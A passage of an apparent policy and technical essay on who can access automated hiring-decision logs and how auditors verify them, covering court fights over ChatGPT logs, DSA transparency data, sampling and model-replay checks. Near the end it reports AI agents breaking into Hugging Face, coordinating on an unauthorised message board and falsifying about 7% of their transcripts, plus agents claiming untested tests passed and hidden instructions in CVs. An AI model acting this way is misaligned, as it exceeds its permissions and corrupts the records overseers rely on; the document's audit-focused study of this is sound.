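Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform cannot simply choose friendly researchers, as it could under a voluntary scheme. But the Act does not cover an ordinary employer. LinkedIn is designated as a very large platform, so a researcher could ask for data on how it recommends jobs to men and women, provided the study concerned a systemic risk. She could not use the Act to see how an employer's model scored the applicants who followed those recommendations. She would have to persuade the employer to cooperate or ask applicants to obtain their own records and share them. Asking applicants would miss everyone who didn't respond, and those who did might be unusually dissatisfied.

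### Suppliers, insurers and courts

The supplier and the insurer get access mostly through their contracts with the employer. The supplier needs the employer's cut-offs and overrides to find faults in its model, but it rarely needs applicants' names. The insurer can make cover conditional on seeing the records behind a claim, so the employer may lose its cover if it refuses. Both contracts should specify which fields the supplier or insurer may see and forbid it to use them for anything else, since an insurer that also sells health policies might want to use information about applicants' disabilities in that business.

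A court can order wider disclosure. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment reaffirms that a national court may demand other people's personal data, weigh the interests involved, and then pass all or part of the data to the opposing side. In trade-secret lawsuits, EU rules also let a judge allow only a small group to see secret documents, provided the group includes at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Those rules do not directly govern discrimination claims, but they show how a court could let the applicant's lawyer examine the model while keeping it from the supplier's competitors.

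### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A public dispute over access to AI logs is under way in New York, where *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers want ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. OpenAI wants to limit what they see, and many users want conversations they deleted to stay deleted.

The users' interest prevailed at first. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs and instead asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI replied that it also had to consider users' preferences and privacy laws around the world.

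On 13 May 2025 Wang ruled for the publishers and ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she complained that the company still had not said whether it had taken steps to preserve the data, or even whether it could. Three days later she turned down OpenAI's request to reconsider (Wang 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

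Users then tried to intervene. One of them, Aidan Hunt, said he had sometimes given ChatGPT highly sensitive personal and commercial information. Slashdot reports that he called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program" and objected that nobody had warned users about it. Wang rejected his request. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported the hearing. The inference seems fair, but it doesn't show how many such users there were, and the order applied equally to people who had deleted medical questions.

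A settlement on this point restored part of the users' position. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, which might include deleted chats from that summer, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

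The next dispute was about who could read the logs. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the publishers had asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. In her view, OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and keeping the logs under the court's confidentiality order would not protect users.

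Stein affirmed that order on 5 January 2026. According to Lee, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but found them adequately protected by the small sample (less than 0.05% of the logs by the court's count), the removal of identifying details and the confidentiality order. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the authorities tap. He found that even chats that did not reproduce any articles were relevant, because they could show how ChatGPT's answers generally affect the market for news, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence.

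The publishers also had a statistical reason to want the whole sample. If OpenAI hands over 5,000 conversations that match its search, nobody outside the company can tell what share of all conversations they represent or how many the search missed. An applicant who alleges age discrimination has the same difficulty if the employer sends her only the rejections of people over 60. She also needs the younger applicants' results and someone other than the employer to choose the sample.

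OpenAI took two and a half months to remove the identifying details from the 20 million conversations. An employer that hashes each field separately could omit names and addresses from a sample much faster, though it would still have to check the free text of CVs and recruiters' comments.

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The judge appears not to have ruled on the request. In November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could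 decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### People who don't know there is anything to ask for

These rights help only a party that knows it has reason to use them. In June 2026 an OpenAI system accessed an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The government went at least 72 days without being told, and OpenAI knew for at least ten of them. Only OpenAI, which held the log of its system's actions, could have known. A right of access would not have helped the government, because it had no reason to send OpenAI a request.

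Some delay in reporting an intrusion is reasonable, since a company that reports before it understands the facts may name the wrong victim. But the law often lets the log's holder decide how long to wait. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a personal-data breach to report it to the authority. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but that duty does not include telling the victim.

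The same thing could happen in hiring without any intrusion. Suppose the supplier discovers that model 4.2 has been misreading two-column CVs and scored 3,000 applicants to 40 employers too low. Each received an ordinary rejection, so none has a reason to ask for her record. Each employer's contract with the supplier should therefore require the supplier to notify the employer by a deadline, such as 14 days from discovery, and require the employer to tell the applicants. The supplier should also log the discovery when it happens. An auditor can then measure how long the supplier waited to give notice, provided it recorded the discovery honestly.

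### Arguments for and against secrecy

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could submit 1,000 invented applications, collect 1,000 explanations and use them to build a rough copy of the model. Applicants who learn that a forklift licence adds 12 points may claim one they don't have. Uber and Ola made a similar argument about fraud detection, since a driver who knows which behaviour raises his fraud score can avoid it and keep cheating. Every extra copy of the log, including one on a regulator's server, also gives thieves another copy to steal.

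Secrecy also protects the holder of the records from challenge. While Dun & Bradstreet was invoking its trade secrets, CK could not find out why she had been refused a phone contract on the basis of a score that showed good credit. OpenAI's defence of its users' privacy also limited the evidence against OpenAI. The privacy argument may still have been sincere, and the judges took it seriously, but no separate party represented the users.

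Trade secrecy can justify limiting who reads the log, but it is a poor reason to keep out everyone outside the company. A company worried about competitors should be able to show the log to a neutral expert who has a legal duty to keep it confidential. If it still objects, it is probably worried about what the expert would find. Redaction and zero-knowledge proofs can narrow the disagreement further by reducing what the expert has to see.

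### Access to the hiring log

The table below applies these rules to the employer in the EU. Where the law sets no rule, as is mostly the case for the supplier, the insurer and the researcher, the entries are recommendations. The employer should log the date and purpose each time someone opens a record, because the applicant has a right to that information and because logging discourages colleagues from opening records out of curiosity.

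| Party | View it gets | Basis | What the employer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her application as stored, score, reason and time of review; an explanation where the law requires one | GDPR, Article 15; later also AI Act, Article 86 | Other applicants' records; usually the recruiter's name; trade secrets if an authority or court agrees |
| Recruiter | Her own reviews and their times | GDPR, Article 15 | Applicants' details and colleagues' reviews |
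| Supplier | Cut-offs, overrides and outcomes under the shared application number | Contract | Names and recruiters' comments |
| Data-protection authority | Any record it needs for its work | GDPR, Article 58 | Nothing on grounds of trade secrecy |
| Market surveillance authority | Automatic logs and documentation | AI Act, from December 2027 | Records unrelated to its request |
| Researcher | Monthly results by group, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone | Employer's consent | Everything |
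| Insurer | Coded records for the claim; evidence that the employer met the policy's conditions | Insurance policy | Unrelated applicants; legal advice |
| Court | The records it orders the employer to produce | Court procedure | Only what the court allows |
| Applicant's lawyer in a lawsuit | Her full record and a sample of others without names, chosen by someone other than the employer | Court order | Names; model details that the court reserves for experts |
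| Witness | Top hashes and consistency proofs | Contract | All content |

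## Auditing the records step by step

An auditor with lawful access to the hiring log still has to turn its records into findings that the employer, the supplier and the rejected applicant cannot easily dismiss. Suppose a regulator appoints her to examine one year of decisions. The order of her work matters, because a careful calculation on an incomplete log gives a precise wrong answer. She would proceed like this:

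1. Fix the question, the rules to check and the population of decisions.
2. Verify that the records match the top hashes the employer published.
3. Test whether every decision in the population has a record.
4. Draw a sample and compare it with evidence from outside the log.
5. Re-perform some of the decisions.
6. Run every check that a computer can do on all the records.
7. Classify each rule as kept, broken or undecidable.
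8. Report the findings, including the questions she could not answer.

### Fixing the question and the population

An auditor cannot determine from any log whether a hiring system is fair, but she might be able to determine whether applicants in group A passed the screening in 2026 at least four-fifths as often as applicants in group B. She has to decide whether passing means only scoring above the cut-off or also getting through the recruiter's review, and whether someone who applied three times counts once or three times. She should write these choices down before she sees any results, so that neither she nor the employer can pick the version that gives the answer they prefer.

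The auditor should define the population independently of the log, for example as every application the employer received that year. If she defined it as every record in the log, the audit would miss any application whose record had been deleted.

The auditor also needs to know what the fields mean in practice. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise analysts to set their purpose first, read some logs by hand, and only then settle the exact question. The auditor can read a few dozen records this way and leave them out of her later sample, so that the early reading doesn't influence the result.

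### Checking integrity, then completeness

The auditor recomputes the hashes and compares the top-level ones with the copies that witnesses hold. At this point, Du and Chen sort records into three groups: certified (every check passes), suspect (a check fails) and missing (another record or a receipt refers to the record, but it is not there). Only certified records count towards a finding, so the auditor doesn't have to discard the rest because of one damaged entry.

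An unchanged log may still be incomplete. Tracing records from the log back to real applicants can reveal false records but not missing ones. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from a list that someone else made and look for each item in the log. The supplier's invoices are one such list. A job board's count of submitted applications is a better check, because it also includes any that the employer discarded before scoring.

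She should match the items one by one, because the totals would still agree if the log lacked 7,000 applications but contained 7,000 duplicates. She should also check for gaps in the application numbers and days with unusually few records.

### How missing records change a fairness test

Suppose 40,000 of the year's applicants belong to group A and 60,000 to group B. The auditor divides group A's pass rate by group B's to get the selection-rate ratio. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is generally evidence of adverse impact. A low ratio is a reason to investigate further, but it does not by itself prove discrimination. New York City's bias-audit law relies on similar ratios.

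The table shows what happens if the employer deletes 7,000 rejected applicants in group A.

| Log | Group A passed | Group B passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 applications | 12,000 of 40,000 (30%) | 27,000 of 60,000 (45%) | 0.67 |
| After the deletion | 12,000 of 33,000 (36%) | 27,000 of 60,000 (45%) | 0.81 |

The employer now passes the screen, and each of the remaining 93,000 records is genuine. Statistical tests would add false confidence, because with so many records the margin of error around 0.81 is tiny. The auditor discovers the problem only when she compares the log with an outside count of 100,000.

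She can then work out how much the missing records matter. If all 7,000 were rejected applicants from group A, the ratio is 0.67. If all were group A applicants who passed, it is 1.06, so the log cannot show whether the employer passed the screen. A smaller gap might not matter. If 600 records were missing and the log gave a ratio of 0.68, 600 extra passes in group A would raise it only to 0.70. Du and Chen treat missing evidence in much the same way when they apportion responsibility for accidents. Such gaps widen the range of possible findings, so destroying records can create uncertainty but cannot fully clear anyone.

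### Checking the EU's database of moderation decisions

Researchers have run this kind of comparison on hundreds of millions of automated and human decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file each content moderation decision, with reasons, in a central database "without undue delay". The largest platforms also publish periodic reports with totals, which should cover the same decisions.

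*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compares all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own reports. X filed 466,400 records but reported 2.05 million actions in only 54 days. It marked every record as involving no automation, although it reported that 74% of its actions against accounts were automated. TikTok reported that it had removed 45% of non-advertising content automatically, compared with 95% in the database. The periods covered by the records and the reports overlapped only partly, which could explain some of the differences, but hardly the size of the gap between X's records and its reported actions.

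At least one error looks unintentional. Snapchat attributed several hundred records to "trusted flaggers", the expert bodies that EU countries appoint to report illegal content, before any country had appointed one. The company already had an internal programme with the same name.

The European Commission then introduced common templates for the reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) used 630 million records from the second half of 2025 to test whether the templates had helped. The table compares how many actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

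| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube's two counts for advertisements differed by less than 2%, so the company can evidently produce figures that match. In some other cases, the records outnumbered the reported actions. Snapchat filed 1.76 million records of actions that followed a notice of illegal content but reported only 2,961 such actions. Counting records by day would also have revealed problems, because X filed none on 52 days and TikTok filed none on 36.

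These differences show that the sources are inconsistent, but not which is right. Platforms may count in different ways or have separate teams for each source. Trujillo and colleagues also point out that nobody can detect an action a platform left out of both sources. They build on a proposal in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), which would add a check against the platforms' internal data. For the hiring audit, comparing the employer's log with the employer's annual report would be a similarly weak check. A count from the job board is a much stronger one.

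### How many records to sample

Some questions, such as whether the stored application matches what the applicant sent, require a person to compare a record with outside evidence. The auditor can't do this for 100,000 records, so she checks a random sample.

Suppose a share *p* of the records contain an error. The chance that one randomly chosen record is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all *n* records in a sample are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a clean sample would be unlikely if errors were that common:

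(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05)

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(1 − p) is negative. For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so she needs 59 records. If she finds no errors in them, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Ruling out 1% takes 299 records, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The size of the log makes almost no difference to these numbers unless the sample is a large part of the log.

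The claim fails if any of the 59 records contains an error. She could instead have planned to allow one error, which takes a sample of 93 records, but she must choose between these plans before she looks at any records.

The formula assumes she recognises every error she sees. If she catches only a share *s* of them, she must replace p with s · p. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) made this adjustment when planning how many records of AI agents' test runs to read. To rule out a 5% rate of flaws, they needed about 75 records if human readers caught 80% of flaws, and about 120 if an AI model caught half.

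Random sampling often misses rare, deliberate manipulation. Suppose 50 rejected applicants complain, and the employer had recorded a false review for each of them. A random sample of 299 records has only a 14% chance of including any of the 50, and a sample of 2,995 has a 78% chance. Even though all 50 complainants' reviews were false, the auditor could truthfully report that fewer than 1% of all reviews were false.

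She therefore needs a second sample of cases where somebody had a reason to cheat. It would include every complaint, scores just below the cut-off, overrides, entries that reached the independent recorder late, and reviews that took only a few seconds. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend looking at cases near a threshold and sampling extra cases that are rare but important. This second sample does not represent the average record, so she should report its results separately.

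### When the operator chooses the data

The auditor should draw the sample herself. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) explains that a measure such as the selection-rate ratio depends on the data the auditor receives, so an operator can reshape that data to appear compliant. Suppose the employer supplies 1,000 genuine files, 400 from group A and 600 from group B, matching the group proportions in the whole log. A fair draw would contain about 120 people from group A who passed. If the employer includes 148 instead, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, and all the files still pass the integrity checks.

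*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier work by Fukuchi and colleagues on how a company can deceive others by publishing a selected dataset as proof of its fairness. The auditor can prevent this by choosing record numbers at random from a complete log after the employer has published the log's top hash. If the employer learned the numbers earlier, it could alter those records before publishing the hash.

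A bolder employer could change outcomes instead of deleting records. Changing 2,400 of group A's 28,000 rejections to passes would bring the ratio to 0.80, while reaching the same ratio by deletion would take 6,667 deleted rejections. If the employer made the changes before publishing the top hash, the log would be complete and would pass every integrity check.

The auditor can detect these changes with a second source. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) analyses an operator that gives an auditor more favourable answers than its real decisions, and an auditor who has another, imperfect view of those decisions. In the hiring case, the applicants can provide that view. The altered log shows that 14,400 people in group A passed, but the employer had rejected one in six of them. By the sampling formula, the auditor needs to contact 17 of them to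 have a 95% chance of finding one who reports a rejection. Some people won't reply or will misremember, so she should ask for the email they received.

The auditor can also compare the results with outside information. If group A passes comparable screenings at other employers about 30% of the time, the auditor has reason to ask why the rate here is 37%. But designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation is an open problem, according to *Robust ML Auditing*. An operator may also treat auditors' test cases differently from real ones. The supplier could recognise invented applications and score them generously, so auditors have good reason to re-perform logged decisions as well as submit new applications.

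### Replaying a decision

If the hiring model is a fixed formula, an auditor can replay the decision exactly, and the applicant who scored 41 should score 41 again. A different score proves that the record, the stored input or the model version is wrong.

Developers can also make a large neural network's calculations exactly repeatable if they plan for it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested this on fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a customer's needs. It replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced every one to the last bit. Its system raised no false alarms in 15,000 checks on honest records.

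Rerunning a request seldom reliably reproduces the original output when a supplier runs the language model for many customers. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The supplier's servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The resulting differences can change which token (a word or part of a word) the model picks when it rates two almost equally. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that such mismatches are rare, but that the rest of the text usually diverges after the first one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through the same model 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different outputs.

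*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adds that customers can't reduce the randomness of some of the latest models. A model run on the researchers' own machine, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, did replay exactly.

Researchers disagree about how far better software can solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues say that existing techniques can remove much of the variation on fixed hardware. Du and Chen found that processing requests together still broke exact replay under those techniques. They therefore require the server to handle one request at a time, which would be expensive for a busy supplier. *LLM-42* describes a compromise in which the server generates text quickly, checks it with a slower method that always gives the same result, and redoes any part that doesn't match.

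Without exact replay, the auditor can run the decision many times and look at the spread. Suppose she scores the rejected applicant's file 100 times:

- If the results range from 38 to 44, the recorded 41 is plausible and the applicant would have failed every time.
- If they range from 60 to 64, somebody used another model, another input or another setting, or the record is false.
- If they range from 40 to 55, the record may be accurate, but the rejection depended partly on chance. The employer ought to know that about its system, and so ought the applicant.

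### Checking a model's output token by token

Repeated runs take time and can't reveal subtle substitutions. The auditor has reason to look for substitutions because the model version in a record is only the supplier's claim. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 services were statistically incompatible with those of the models Meta had released. A provider may have compressed a model to save money without telling anyone, which need not be fraud, but a compressed model may score some applicants differently.

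Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive test that uses the recorded random seed. To choose a token, a language model computes a value for every candidate and adds random noise:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's value for candidate *i*, gᵢ is the noise that the seed determines, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. The software picks the candidate with the highest z. An auditor who has the seed and a trusted copy of the model can recompute all these numbers. For each position in the recorded text she calculates how far the recorded token falls short of the one she would have expected:

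δ = z(expected token) − z(recorded token)

The difference is zero when the tokens match and usually small when they differ only because of rounding. Large values, or too many small ones, suggest a different model or settings. The auditor feeds the recorded text to the model instead of letting it generate its own, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the researchers couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature when the test had to tolerate several types of hardware, but they could when the auditor's equipment matched the provider's.

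A score of 41 is only one or two tokens long, so the auditor would have to pool hundreds of applications. She could then show that the supplier had generally used the wrong model, but she could hardly show that a particular applicant's score was false. She would also need the seed and the hardware type, which the employer and supplier should add to the generation settings in each record.

If nobody saved the seed, the auditor can measure how probable the recorded text is under the model the supplier claims to have used. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as much text as it would with the seed. A dishonest supplier that ran a different model can also defeat this test by adjusting that model's temperature.

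*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that needs no help from the provider. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the live service and uses her own copy of the model the provider claims to run to score how surprising each answer is. Honest providers choose different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a shared shift before counting the answers that are still unusually surprising.

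The researchers simulated providers that secretly answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. The method detected at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 test settings and wrongly accused honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. It detected none in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the claimed model, taken from the developer's own platform. When the same release came from another provider, the method detected 69%. The test also examines the current service, and the supplier may have switched models since June.

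Both methods require a copy of the model, which the supplier may refuse to give. *IMMACULATE* (2026) would let the supplier be audited without handing one over. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model in advance and commits to the intermediate values behind each answer. When an auditor selects answers to check, the supplier proves cryptographically that their intermediate values stayed within an allowed distance of what the committed model would produce.

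### Testing every record

A program can check simple rules on all 100,000 records in seconds, so there is no reason to check only a sample. It can confirm that the software compared every score with the cut-off in force, that each rejection has a review with an earlier timestamp, and that no recruiter reviewed 400 files in an hour.

Searching the whole log for patterns can produce false discoveries. If the auditor compares pass rates for 100 subgroups using a 5% significance threshold, she should expect about five false alarms even if the employer treated everyone alike. To reduce this risk, she can search one half of the records and test any patterns she finds on the other half. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested this safeguard on data shuffled to remove every real pattern. The search reported at least one false pattern in 22.6% of runs, but a false pattern survived confirmation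 in only 8.4% of runs.

A fixed list of checks also misses some problems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews 15 failures of an AI agent system in daily use. The existing audit would have fully caught none of them beforehand, and 12 involved something nobody had thought to check. Checks added after each failure would have blocked at least part of a repeat in 13 cases. An auditor should therefore set aside some time to read records without a checklist and to ask applicants and recruiters what went wrong.

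### Using AI models to read long logs

Programs can compare numbers and times, but they can't easily judge a recruiter's comments or an agent's account of its work. The records can also be far too long for people to read. Mohl and colleagues note that a single task in a test of AI agents can produce between 100 million and one billion tokens.

Keyword searches are cheap but miss a lot. When Dubois and colleagues searched for agents that had refused a task, using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed clear refusals in other words. Auditors increasingly give this work to AI models, whose error rates depend heavily on the task:

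| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling customer-service conversations | Over 85% agreement with people | *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) |
| Flagging problems in agents' test runs | People confirmed 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags they checked on three tests | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) |
| Finding which agent caused a failure, and at which step | 53.5% right on the agent, 14.2% on the step | Research that Du and Chen cite |
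| Locating errors in 148 long agent logs | 11% right for the best model | A 2025 test that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites |

The low figures come from older models, and newer ones may do better. The high figures for flagged problems don't show how many problems the AI model missed, so they are less reassuring than they look. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* deliberately leaves out misses, which are much harder to check in long transcripts.

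Mohl and colleagues compared their AI readers with human graders on 742 transcripts. The AI readers found some flaws that people would probably have missed when reading transcripts at random, but they overlooked others, and their performance varied widely with the type of flaw, the test and the model. The human graders could see the AI readers' results, which may have increased agreement between the two.

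Long logs are hard for people to check as well. In *MASIF* (2026), human reviewers rechecked labelled logs and found 21 more failures in 11 of them. Some agents had claimed that their tests passed when they had not run them. *MASIF* suggests linking each such claim to its evidence, which may be far away in the log. A hiring agent that writes "the recruiter approved this rejection" should likewise include the number of the approval record.

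Even a good AI reader produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records contain a discriminatory comment, and the reader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag 2,078 records, only 80 of which contain such a comment. A person has to read all the flagged records before the auditor accuses anyone.

The auditor can measure how many faults the AI model misses by planting known faults in a copy of the log and checking what share the model finds. That share is *s* in the sampling formula. She should also have people read a random sample of the records that the model didn't flag. An applicant's CV could contain hidden instructions to an AI model, so she should not give the model access to any tool that can change the log or her findings.

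### Reporting what the log cannot decide

At the end the auditor gives each rule one of the three results that Nian and colleagues distinguish: kept, broken or undecidable. Her report on the log with 7,000 missing records might contain these findings, with invented figures for the reviews:

| Question | Finding | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Do the records match the published top hashes? | Yes, all 93,000 | None |
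| Does every application have a record? | No; 7,000 have none | The employer's intake files |
| Did a recruiter review each rejection before the email? | Of 54,000 recorded rejections: kept for 53,100, broken for 60, undecidable for 840 | Review times that the software failed to save |
| Did group A pass at least four-fifths as often as group B? | Undecidable; the ratio lies between 0.67 and 1.06 | Group and outcome for the missing applicants |

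The reported compliance rate depends on how the auditor treats undecidable cases. If she leaves them out, the employer followed the review rule for 99.9% of rejections. If she counts all 840 against the employer, the rate is 98.3%. If the 7,000 missing applications were also rejections without a review, it falls to 87%. An employer would naturally quote the first figure, so the auditor should report all three together and explain what each assumes.

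For every question she can't answer from the records, she should also say who might still hold the evidence and how soon they will delete it. The email provider's log could show which of the 7,000 missing applicants received a rejection, and the job board may still have their applications.

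## Securing the auditor's independence and access

In the hiring example a regulator appointed the auditor, but employers more often choose the auditor themselves, pay her and decide which records she sees. Each of these powers can change what she reports. An employer that receives a report listing 840 undecidable rejections may hire a different auditor next year, so an auditor who wants the work again could verify every hash and draw her sample correctly, then play down the missing applications.

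### The Gujarat pollution experiment

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom they hired and paid. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, and an audit firm could serve one plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

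The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
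4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully about the plants that were not paying it, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

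About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at the other plants also inflated the figure, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

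Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which gave only the worst polluters much reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded ten times the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Reported readings jumped when pay for accuracy began, so that part probably helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have changed much, since an unchecked auditor could keep the extra money. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

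### How far the result applies to decision logs

The hiring auditor faces the same conflict of interest, and her work is in one respect easier to recheck. A factory's wastewater changes from day to day, so an auditor can blame a mismatch on timing. A record fixed by a published top hash stays the same, and a second auditor who examines it should reach the same finding. If the first auditor invented ten findings and the second rechecks each with a probability of 20%, the chance that at least one comes up for rechecking is:

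1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Paying auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, is harder to do with logs. The engineers there could measure the pollution themselves, but two log auditors can agree about an entry that was false when the recruiter made it. Paying auditors to agree would therefore reward them for trusting the log. It would be better to pay them for finding faults that a third party had planted in a copy of the log, as already suggested for testing AI readers.

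Random assignment needs somebody with authority over both sides. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. An employer could voluntarily approximate random assignment by letting a union and the supplier strike names from a list of auditors, drawing one of the rest at random, and paying the fee to a third party before work starts. The appointment should probably last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for settings where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A log auditor may need weeks just to understand the fields, whereas a pollution auditor spends about a day at the plant on each visit.

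We should not expect the 80% figure to carry over to algorithm audits. Everyone in Gujarat already considered the old reports unreliable, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on algorithm audits, so we don't know how much they could improve. The emissions result probably generalises better. An honest report of 7,000 missing applications will change little if no regulator, court or customer penalises the employer for the gap.

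### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

An auditor who takes no money from a company may still lack access to its records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms on which they worked.

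The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an unauthorised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits to run an OpenAI model over transcripts that were far too long for them to read.

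OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the later visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although gaps within transcripts reduced the activity they could see to a little over 90%. This second source, unlike the job board's count in the hiring audit, came from the company under investigation. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators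 evaluated.

The terms limited what the investigators could examine and publish:

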